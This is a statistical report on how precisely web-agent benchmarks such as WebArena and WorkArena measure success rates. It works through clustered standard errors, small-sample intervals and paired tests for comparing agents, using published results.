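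The printed 1.5 looks slightly too low even for this purpose. The bootstrap redraws each template separately, so the errors of the seven task categories should determine the overall error. To calculate it, we multiply each category's error by its number of templates, square the products, add them up, take the square root and divide by 33. This reproduces the printed error to within 0.1 points for the other three agents in the table, but gives 1.8 rather than 1.5 for GPT-4o.

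The 2.7 points come from the binomial formula, which treats the episodes as 330 independent draws, each with its own randomly chosen template. WorkArena instead runs exactly ten episodes per template, so the score can't vary by drawing too many easy templates. The formula therefore overstates how much the score would vary with new seeds. It also understates how much the score would vary with new templates, because 330 independent draws would have covered far more than 33 of them. The formula is still commonly used. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used it for all their scores of 0 or 1, including a result of 45.5 ± 2.7 for a later version of GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

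To estimate the error for new templates, treat each template's average as a single result and look at how much the 33 averages vary. Drouin and colleagues published averages for categories and not for templates, but those are enough for a lower limit:

| Category | Templates | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering lists | 6 | 0.0% |
| Sorting lists | 6 | 10.0% |
| Forms | 5 | 40.0% |
| Menus | 2 | 60.0% |
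| Dashboards | 4 | 62.5% |
| Service catalogue | 9 | 77.8% |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 80.0% |

If we assign each of the 33 templates its category's average, the values have a standard deviation of 31.6 points, which gives a standard error of $31.6/\sqrt{33} = 5.5$ points. The true standard error must be higher, because templates within a category also differ from each other.

How much higher follows from an identity. With the same number of episodes per template, the variance of all the scores splits exactly into two parts, where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on template $t$:

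$$\hat p(1-\hat p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } \hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}_{\text{within templates}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the } \hat p_t}_{\text{between templates}}$$

The left side is 0.245 for GPT-4o. The error for new seeds depends only on the part within templates, so an error of 1.5 to 1.8 points puts that part at about 0.07 to 0.10. That leaves 0.14 to 0.17 between templates, which corresponds to an error of 6.6 to 7.3 points for new templates. The same identity means that, for a given score, the more consistent an agent is within templates, the more its score depends on which templates the benchmark includes. A very small bootstrap error therefore shouldn't reassure someone interested in other kinds of work.

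### Whether the tasks are the target or a sample

Researchers disagree about whether to consider new templates at all. Miller's framework assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates a more general skill, and the choice of questions is one source of error in that estimate. On this view, the error bar for WorkArena should be 5.5 points or more.

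The obvious objection is that nobody chose the templates at random. Drouin and colleagues chose theirs to cover the main ways of using ServiceNow. Zhou and colleagues picked WebArena's types of website after reviewing about 200 entries in their own browsing histories, then asked the task writers for creative tasks and offered them ChatGPT prompts for inspiration. It is hard to say what population these templates represent, and no formula can correct for an unrepresentative choice. Someone who only wants to know which agent solves more of WebArena's 812 tasks doesn't need to identify that population.

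A recent experiment shows how much an agent's score on a fixed list of tasks can differ from its general skill. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Pierluca D'Oro, who worked with colleagues at Meta on scripts that repeat a model's recorded clicks and typing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on desktop computers, the script scored 71.1% and the frontier model it copied scored 70.6%. The script is smaller than a megabyte and takes no input from the screen. Its score is accurate for those tasks but worthless as an estimate of skill at computer work. A larger error bar would not fix this, because every formula for sampled tasks assumes that the agent has no special knowledge of the sample.

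Imagining a super-population of tasks is still useful when the claim is general, for example that an agent is good at office work in a browser. The reader then needs to know how much the score would change with another equally reasonable set of office tasks. The spread between templates is the only evidence of this in the data, and it is best treated as a minimum. If the claim is only that an agent scored 42.7% on WorkArena and should do so again, the standard error for new seeds is enough.

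For WebArena, treating the tasks as fixed creates a practical problem. The remaining uncertainty comes from the agent's own randomness, and one attempt per task doesn't measure it. Suppose the agent has a probability $x_i$ of solving task $i$. The standard error for the fixed list is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(1-x_i)}$$

The standard error for the fixed task list is zero if the agent always solves the same 191 tasks and never the others. If every task has a 23.5% chance of success, it is 1.5 points, which equals the binomial error and is the maximum for any set of probabilities with that average. The printed 0.7 points could be about right for the fixed list, but only by luck, since single attempts are equally compatible with zero and with 1.5.

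None of these standard errors includes the variation in score from retraining the agent. According to machine learning notes from the University of Edinburgh, a standard error on test data describes only one trained model.

### Related tasks and turns

An agent that can fork one repository on WebArena's GitLab site can probably fork another. The results of such tasks tend to agree, so three of them contain less information about the agent than three results from unrelated templates. Statisticians call each group of related results a cluster. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends allows for the agreement by adding up deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is

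$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on task $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ tasks. If the average is 0.25 and the agent solves all three instances of a template, each deviation from the average is 0.75. Squaring the deviations separately and adding them would give $3 \times 0.75^2 \approx 1.7$, but squaring their sum gives $2.25^2 \approx 5.1$, three times as much. If the agent solves one instance and fails two, the deviations nearly cancel ($0.75 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.25$), and the template contributes only $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the scores within each template agree.

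A bootstrap can do the same job if it redraws whole clusters instead of single results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this with test questions that each have six paraphrases, so a redraw includes all six or none. On WebArena, the equivalent is to redraw 241 templates at random, each with all its instances. The stratified bootstrap, by contrast, keeps every template and redraws only the results within each one.

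Many papers don't publish results task by task, and then a rougher correction has to do. Suppose every cluster has $m$ results with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results in a cluster have correlation $\rho$. The total for one cluster has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ if the results were independent. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

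The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of this ratio. It is unchanged when $\rho = 0$, while at $\rho = 1$ the ratio is $m$ and each cluster counts as one result.

WebArena has 3.4 instances per template on average. Nobody has published the correlation for GPT-4o's results, so the values in the following table are only illustrative.

| Assumed correlation within a template | Design effect | Standard error of the 23.5% |
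|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 points |

The true standard error is unlikely to be at either end of this range. Zhou and colleagues write that instances of one template require similar planning but can require quite different actions, and that their GPT agents often solved only one variation of a template. WorkArena provides a rough estimate of the correlation between episodes of the same template. The increase in standard error from 2.7 to at least 5.5 points is a design effect of at least about 4, which implies a correlation of at least 0.34 with ten episodes per template. A correlation of 0.34 on WebArena would make the standard error 2.0 points. WebArena's clusters also vary in size, which increases the error a little further.

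WebLINX has much larger clusters, so even a weak correlation between turns can double the standard error. Its split with familiar websites contains about 18 scored turns per recording, all from one conversation with one goal and usually on one site. A model that misunderstands the page layout in one turn may well misunderstand it in the next. If the 2,650 turns behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score come in groups of similar size, a correlation of 0.05 within each group would raise the standard error from 0.6 to 0.8 points, and a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 1.3.

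Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains each maths problem in ten languages. The correlations in the last column were calculated for this report by solving the design-effect formula for the correlation, using the average cluster size.

| Benchmark | Questions and clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
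|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 in 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | About 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 in 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | About 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 in 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | About 0.1 |

MGSM has ten results per cluster, like WorkArena with ten seeds. Its naive standard error needs to be nearly doubled, and GPT-4o's on WorkArena needs to be at least doubled. RACE-H has about as many results per cluster as WebArena, but its naive standard error needs only a 10% increase. Benchmarks like MGSM and RACE-H don't involve browsers, so their correlations may not carry over to web agents, but they show that the clustered standard error can be anywhere from barely larger than the naive one to three times as large. Kaplan also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Those errors would need to be multiplied by about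 1.7 to 2.5.

The clustered standard error applies to claims about new templates or new conversations. For a claim about the same 812 WebArena tasks, the clusters are fixed along with the tasks, and the binomial standard error is still an upper bound as long as the agent's attempts are independent of each other.

### Intervals for small sets of tasks

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that measured success rates scatter around the true one in a symmetrical bell curve. This works well for a score of 23.5% on 812 tasks, but it can give unusable intervals with only ten episodes. GPT-4o's 8 successes in 10 on the knowledge base template would have an interval of 55% to 105%, which includes impossible success rates. GPT-3.5's 0 in 10 would have an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of success.

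Such intervals also miss the true rate far too often. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten episodes, which gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The interval also misses the true rate in rare runs with unusually many successes, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. Miller recommends the normal approximation for benchmarks with a large number of questions, and ten is too few.

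Two better methods are easy to calculate. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from the measured rate. It includes every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the result. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

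The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the bell curve. The earlier range of 12% to 74% for 4 successes in 10 is an exact interval. For an agent with a true rate of 10% and ten episodes, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time and the exact interval 99%. The exact interval always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but can fall slightly below it.

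| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% to 70% | 17% to 69% | 12% to 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 133 of 170 | 72.0% to 84.4% | 71.4% to 83.8% | 71.3% to 84.2% |

Zero successes in ten attempts are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 31%. An agent that can do a task one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. The upper limit is lower with a larger sample. For the 235 failures at WorkArena level 3, the exact limit is 1.6%. For most web benchmarks, choosing between Wilson and exact intervals matters far less than avoiding the normal approximation when there are few episodes or nearly all have the same result.

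Both methods assume that results are independent. When results come in clusters, a simple correction is to divide the number of episodes by the design effect before using the formula. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.34, WebArena's 812 tasks would count as about 450 independent tasks.

### How precisely WebArena measures people

WebArena's human score of 78.24% is often used as the target for agents. It comes from 133 successes in 170 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 84%. Each task came from a different template, so the interval needs no adjustment for related tasks. The sample has a slightly higher share of tasks that ask for information than the full benchmark (46%, compared with 40% of all 812 tasks), but correcting for this would raise the score by less than half a point.

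A bigger problem is that there were only five students. A careful student will do better than a careless one on many tasks at once, so the results form five clusters. Suppose each student did 34 tasks and the correlation within a student's results was 0.05, an illustrative value. The design effect would be 2.65, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 5.2 points, and the interval would run from about 68% to 88%. Even that interval is too narrow, because five people are too few to estimate how much people differ.

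Zhou and colleagues also describe the students as weaker on tasks that ask for information (59 of 79, or 74.68%) than on the others (74 of 91, or 81.32%). The Wilson intervals are 64% to 83% and 72% to 88%, which overlap so much that the difference may well be due to chance.

In 2023, none of this mattered much, because the best agent scored 14%. It matters now. The three highest scores on Steel's leaderboard date from December 2025 to February 2026. The leaderboard takes them from the projects' own reports:

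| Who | Successes out of total | Score | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five students (2023) | 133 of 170 | 78.2% | 71.4% to 83.8% |
| WebTactix, using DeepSeek V3.2 | 594 of 812 | 73.2% | 70.0% to 76.1% |
| OpAgent, using Gemini 3 Pro | About 581 of 812 | 71.6% | 68.4% to 74.5% |
| ColorBrowserAgent, using GPT-5 | About 578 of 812 | 71.2% | 68.0% to 74.2% |

Steel lists WebTactix at 74.3% because the project excluded 13 tasks it marked as not applicable and divided 594 by 799. The table counts those tasks as failures so that all three agents have the same denominator. If WebTactix had solved all 13, its score would be 74.8%. None of the three agents uses a model from the second half of 2026, so their scores don't measure what the newest models could do.

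All three agents' intervals overlap the students' interval. The human score is compatible with people being ten points better than WebTactix, or slightly worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human score, whose standard error is twice the agent's even before allowing for differences between students. Testing the same five students on all 812 tasks would lower the binomial error to 1.4 points, but it would still measure only those five people. Giving fewer tasks each to many more people would be a better use of the same effort.

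## Testing whether one agent beats another

To judge whether the gap between two scores is statistically significant, it is better to use the standard error of the gap than to check whether the scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap. The five students who attempted WebArena tasks in 2023 scored 78.2%, and the agent WebTactix later scored 73.2%. Their intervals overlap, and the gap is not significant. But for two well-known WebArena scores, the intervals overlap even though the gap is significant.

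### The standard error of a gap

Chance can move either score up or down, and both movements change the gap. If the two scores are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error is 3.2 points for the students' score and 1.6 for WebTactix's, so the 5.1-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 and is 1.4 times that size. If people and the agent had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. This probability is the p-value (p = 0.15). Researchers usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05, which for this test means a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors.

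If two scores each have a standard error of 2 points, their 95% intervals extend 3.9 points on either side, so the intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 7.8 points. But the standard error of the gap is only 2.8 points ($2\sqrt{2}$), so any gap above 5.5 points is significant. A gap between 5.5 and 7.8 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists got this case wrong.

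Bars that show one standard error, as most web-agent tables do, have the opposite problem: they can make a difference look significant when it isn't. In the same example, the bars stop overlapping at a gap of 4 points, where p is still 0.16. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb that two independent averages with similar standard errors differ significantly if they are about three of those standard errors apart. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* recommends plotting the interval for the difference whenever the difference is what matters.

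### Four gaps in the BrowserGym results

In 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues published scores with standard errors for six models, which is enough to test any pair of them:

| Benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Gap and its standard error | Gap in standard errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena level 1 | o1 Mini, 56.7 ± 2.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56.4 ± 2.7 | 0.3 ± 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
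| WebLINX | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.7 ± 0.6 | GPT-4o, 12.5 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 36.2 ± 1.7 | GPT-4o, 31.4 ± 1.6 | 4.8 ± 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| WorkArena level 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 39.1 ± 3.2 | GPT-4o, 8.5 ± 1.8 | 30.6 ± 3.7 | 8.3 | Below 0.001 |

On WorkArena level 1, o1 Mini leads by one episode, with 187 successes against 186. On WebLINX, the printed error bars just touch, at 13.1, but a gap this large would not be unusual between two equally good models.

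The level 2 gap would remain significant unless correlation between related tasks inflated its variance about 18-fold. The paper's introduction ranks GPT-4o second on this level, but in its results table o1 Mini is second, at 14.9 ± 2.3. Claude's lead over o1 Mini is still 6.1 standard errors.

On WebArena, the gap between the two agents is barely significant. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 9.4 points, although the agents' own 95% intervals overlap from 32.9% to 34.6%. This result ignores the similarity between tasks from the same template. If that similarity increased the variance by just 10%, the gap would fall below 1.96 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.04 within templates would be enough to do that. At 0.34, the rough estimate from WorkArena, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors.

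That correction matters only for the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also win on new templates. For these 812 tasks alone, the evidence is at least as strong as it appears in the table.

The other benchmarks support the broader claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4o by 2.3 standard errors on MiniWoB, 2.9 on WorkArena level 1, and 0.1 on AssistantBench, a set of research questions on the open web. One way to combine independent results is to add up the gaps in standard errors and divide by the square root of the number of results. Across these three benchmarks, WebLINX and WebArena, the combined lead is 3.9 standard errors, even without WorkArena level 2. Correcting for related tasks would shrink the lead, but it no longer depends on a borderline result. On VisualWebArena, where tasks need images, GPT-4o won by 2.9 standard errors.

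### Comparing agents task by task

All of these calculations treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. On WebArena, both agents attempt the same 812 tasks, some of which are easy for almost any agent and others hard for all of them. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap hardly changes. The formula for separate samples counts this shared variation as noise in the gap, so it usually overstates the standard error.

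A paired comparison removes the shared part by starting from the difference on each task, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$. The average $\bar d$ of these differences equals the gap between the two success rates. Its standard error depends on how much the differences vary:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

When each score is 0 or 1, the difference is 1 if only agent A solved the task, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they had the same result. With $b$ tasks that only A solved and $c$ that only B solved, the formula becomes, almost exactly,

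$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The fewer tasks the agents disagree on, the smaller the error. Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation $r$ between the two agents' scores across tasks:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by $1-r$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it, which is worth as much as doubling the number of tasks. Miller's own worked example has a slip here. He considers two models with variances of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, and reports that pairing reduces the total from 1/6 to 1/9, a cut of one third. His formula gives 1/12, a cut of one half. (His example of how many questions a benchmark needs reuses the 1/9.)

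A correlation of 0.5 would raise the WebLINX gap from 1.4 to 2.0 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise the WebArena gap from 2.1 to about 2.4. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues released the full traces of their experiments, so other researchers can calculate the actual correlations.

Pairing requires both agents to attempt the same instances. This is automatic on WebArena and WebLINX, as long as neither evaluation drops tasks. On WorkArena, both agents need the same task seeds; otherwise, only the template averages can be paired.

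### The exact McNemar test

For scores of 0 or 1, the usual paired test is McNemar's, published by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947. Its exact version has three steps:

1. Set aside the tasks that both agents solved and those that both failed.
2. Count the remaining tasks that only A solved ($b$) and only B solved ($c$).
3. Calculate how often $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $b$ to $c$.

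The coin stands for the assumption under test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that uses the test, describes this assumption as equal error rates. If it holds, a task on which the agents disagree is as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

with a maximum of 1. The tasks on which the agents agree don't appear in the formula, because they contain no evidence about which agent is better. They still matter for the size of the gap. A split of 20 to 5 is a 15-point lead on 100 tasks and a 2-point lead on 812.

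In *DRBENCHER*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% of the 268 questions correctly and Gemini Flash answered 18.4%. The formula for separate samples gives p = 0.62 for this gap, while the paired test gives p = 0.24. The gap is not significant by either method, but the paired test comes closer to significance.

McNemar's test doesn't work for partial scores like those of WebLINX. For these scores, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, provides a permutation test. The test randomly flips the sign of the difference between the two agents' scores on each task, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

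Both tests assume the tasks are independent. For claims about new templates, Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error. The equivalent in a permutation test on WebLINX would be to flip all the turns of a recording together.

### Guide text on WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* is one of the few web-agent papers that report the numbers needed for this test. One of its experiments compared an agent built on GPT 5.5 with and without written guides. The guide for a task suggests a route through the website, the fields to fill in and points to check, without giving the answer. For a question about the best-selling products in January, for example, it names the right report and the dates to enter. Both versions of the agent had the same memory system and 25-step limit, and each attempted all 165 tasks once.

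After human reviewers had corrected the automatic scores, the agent had 57 successes without guide text (34.5%) and 63 with it (38.2%). The two runs compare as follows:

| | Solved with guide text | Failed with guide text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| Failed without it | 20 | 88 | 108 |
| Total | 63 | 102 | 165 |

The agent gained 20 tasks and lost 14, a net gain of six. A fair coin tossed 34 times splits 20 to 14 or more unevenly 39% of the time, so p = 0.392, as the audit reports. With the same number of disagreements, the guided version would have needed 24 of them to reach significance:

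| Gains and losses | Net gain | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 14 (the actual result) | 6 tasks, 3.6 points | 0.392 |
| 21 and 13 | 8 tasks, 4.8 points | 0.229 |
| 22 and 12 | 10 tasks, 6.1 points | 0.121 |
| 23 and 11 | 12 tasks, 7.3 points | 0.058 |
| 24 and 10 | 14 tasks, 8.5 points | 0.024 |

The p-value depends on which tasks each agent solved, not just on the totals. If the guided agent had solved the same 57 tasks plus six more, the scores would still be 57 and 63, but the tasks that only one agent solved would split 6 to 0 and p would be 0.031.

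The paired standard error of the 3.6-point gain is 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 10.5. For two separate samples, the standard error would be 5.3 points. Because the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.56, pairing reduces the standard error as much as more than doubling the number of tasks would.

With a limit of 15 steps, the totals were 58 and 61, with eight gains and five losses. The audit gives p = 0.549 for this comparison, but a split of 8 to 5 gives 0.581. The printed value matches a split of 7 to 4, which is the result for the 143 tasks that had a guide. The difference is not statistically significant with either value.

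The audit argues that individual gains and losses remain informative because they "show where procedural guidance changes behavior". That is plausible for some tasks. In one, the guide supplied the right search phrase, and in another it sent the agent to an irrelevant page. But an agent that samples its words at random also gains and loses tasks when it is rerun unchanged. In the 15-step results, 22 tasks had no guide, so the two versions should have been nearly identical on them. Yet two of those 22 results changed (9%), compared with 11 of the 143 tasks with a guide (8%). Two tasks are very little evidence, but they are consistent with much of the change being ordinary variation between runs. Running the unguided agent twice would have measured that variation directly.

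A second argument in the audit has a more serious flaw. On the 20 tasks solved only with guide text, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, and the number of runs that hit the step limit fell from seven to one. The audit calls this stronger evidence than the net score. However, the unguided run failed on all 20 of these tasks by definition, and failed runs are often long because the agent keeps going until it runs out of steps. Two runs of an unchanged agent could show the same pattern on the tasks that only the second run solved. A fair comparison of efficiency would use all 165 tasks, or at least include the 14 that the agent solved only without guide text.

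### When only the totals are public

Most papers and leaderboards don't publish results task by task, but the formula for separate samples can still be used. Its p-value is usually too high, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents. Chandrahas relied on this to test a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After a correction for testing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Paired data could have made some of those three significant. Related tasks bias the p-value downward, though, so the formula is a safe choice only where this effect is small.

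The totals also limit how strong the paired evidence can be. The evidence for the leader is strongest if it solved every task its rival solved and a few more. A lead of five tasks is then a 5 to 0 split, which gives p = 0.0625, while 6 to 0 gives p = 0.031. With one attempt per task, a lead of five tasks or fewer therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level on this test. Five tasks are 0.6 percentage points on WebArena, 1.7 on a benchmark of 300 tasks and 3.0 on WebArena-Lite.

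This limit is enough to judge the top of a new benchmark. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, introduced 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted websites, modelled on services such as Slack and Airbnb. Each task has its own template, so there are no groups of instances to correct for. The paper gives these leading scores without error bars:

| Agent and model | Tasks solved out of 300 | Success rate |
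|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | 187 | 62.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 187 | 62.3% |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | 182 | 60.7% |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 167 | 55.7% |

The paper gives Kimi's score as 60.3% in one passage and 60.7% elsewhere. The success rates for the six kinds of website imply 182 completed tasks in total, so 60.7% is correct. Kimi completed five fewer tasks than the leaders. That difference could not be significant under any pattern of results on individual tasks, and the formula for separate samples gives p = 0.67.

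Qwen is 20 tasks behind Codex, which gives p = 0.10 if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. In a paired test, the gap would be significant if their outcomes differed on fewer than about 90 of the 300 tasks. They would differ on about 146 if the agents' successes were unrelated, and on about 65 if they were as closely related as those of the two runs in the WebArena-Lite audit, but those runs shared a model and these don't. The published scores don't show how many outcomes differed, so they can't establish whether the gap is significant. Kerboua and colleagues write that repeated runs would strengthen their conclusions.

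*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) also compares success rates using only totals, for two agents run on WebArena's 812 tasks. Both used GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 1.0. One chose each action after seeing the current page, and the other wrote a complete plan first and kept it available while acting. The first agent scored 38.41% and the planner 36.29%. The gap of 2.1 points has a standard error of 2.4, which gives p = 0.38 and an interval from −2.6 to 6.8 points.

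A paired test would probably not make this result significant. The gap is about 17 tasks, so it would be significant only if the two agents had different outcomes on at most about 65 of the 812 tasks. They would differ on about 380 tasks if their successes were independent, and still on about 170 if their successes had a correlation of 0.56.

The scores are also doubtful. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 812. The success rates for the five kinds of website are all below 13%, so no weighted average of them could reach 38%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues got only 17.4% from GPT-4o Mini on the same benchmark, with a different agent. The first agent's five rates add up to 39.41, suspiciously close to the reported 38.41, so perhaps someone added the rates instead of averaging them. The simple averages are 7.9% and 7.7%, which would leave almost no gap between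 the two agents.

In Shahnovsky and Dror's table, the planner scored lower than the other agent on shopping sites, 2.51% against 5.00%. This result contradicts their suggestion that planning ahead helps on shopping sites, as well as on forums, because the pages are predictable.

They conclude that the planning method "significantly affects the performance". Their results don't support this for the success rate. The evidence is much stronger for another measure, the share of steps in a human solution that the agent also carried out. It averaged 0.82 for the first agent (standard deviation 0.14) and 0.58 for the planner (standard deviation 0.29). Over nearly 800 tasks, that gap is about 20 standard errors. It shows that the planner followed the human route less closely, but not that it solved fewer tasks.

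Totals can also hide a difference in which tasks each agent attempted. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 21.4% of Gemini's answers met the reviewers' criteria for acceptance, compared with 9.5% each for Claude and o3. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, the disagreements between each pair split evenly. If the split was exactly even, the agents had equal acceptance rates on those prompts, and Gemini's apparent lead would have to come from prompts outside the shared set. The paper warns that the paired test does not support its ranking.

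### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A p-value above 0.05 means that chance could fairly easily explain the gap, not that the gap is zero. With few tasks, the test will often miss even a large real advantage. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "no effect" as a common misreading of a confidence interval that contains zero. The guide-text interval contains zero, but it also contains a gain of 10 points, which would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to write guides.

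*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks in a game engine, reports paired results well but labels them poorly. For each of the 55 pairs of agents, it gives the number of tasks that each agent solved and the other did not, along with the exact McNemar p-value. It labels each pair "different" or "tie". One of the ties is between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where Fable alone solved 21 tasks and Opus alone solved five. The p-value is 0.003, or 0.070 after correction for the 55 comparisons. Fable leads by 14.5 percentage points, with an uncorrected 95% interval from about 6 to 23. It is reasonable to be cautious about declaring a winner among so many pairs, but not to call this result a tie. GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings gets the same label, although there one setting alone solved nine tasks and the other alone solved eight.

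To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers have to choose the largest gap they would consider negligible, preferably before seeing the results, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Even identical scores may not be enough. Codex and Claude Code both solved 187 WebArena-Pro tasks, but the interval runs from −7.8 to 7.8 points if their results are treated as independent samples. A correlation of 0.56 between their results would narrow it to about 5 points either way. Codex solved four more tasks on communication sites and two more on travel sites, while Claude Code solved five more on business sites and one more on design and media sites, so their results differed on at least 12 tasks.

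## Deciding how many tasks and repeated runs to use

Researchers can narrow an interval like this by adding tasks or by running the same tasks again. Both cost about the same per episode, but they reduce different sources of error. A second run of WebArena's 812 tasks gives a more precise score for those tasks but does much less to support a claim about web tasks in general.

### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

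Suppose an agent solves task $i$ with probability $x_i$, so that the score of a single attempt has variance $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$. If the $n$ tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one $K$ times, its average score has the variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance within a task, which comes from the agent's randomness and anything else that changes between attempts. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

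Miller gives an example where the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. $\text{Var}(x)$ is then 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6, so the total variance with one run per task is 1/4. A second run halves the 1/6, which reduces the total by a third, to 1/6. Four runs reduce it to 1/8, half the one-run total. Even unlimited runs leave the 1/12, so repetition here can remove at most two thirds of the variance, or 42% of the standard error.

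Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance and takes the same number of episodes as running each original task a second time. With a fixed budget of $N = nK$ episodes, for $n$ tasks run $K$ times each, the variance is $(K\,\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2])/N$, which is smallest when $K = 1$. For a claim about tasks in general, it is therefore better to use every available new task before repeating any.

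WorkArena level 1 runs out of new templates at 33. The formula still applies if templates take the place of tasks and seeds take the place of runs. GPT-4o's results from 2024 are roughly consistent with a variance of 0.10 within templates and 0.145 between them, which gives these standard errors:

| Seeds per template | Episodes | Error for the same 33 templates | Error for new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
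| 1 | 33 | 5.5 points | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 99 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 330 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 990 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 6.6 |

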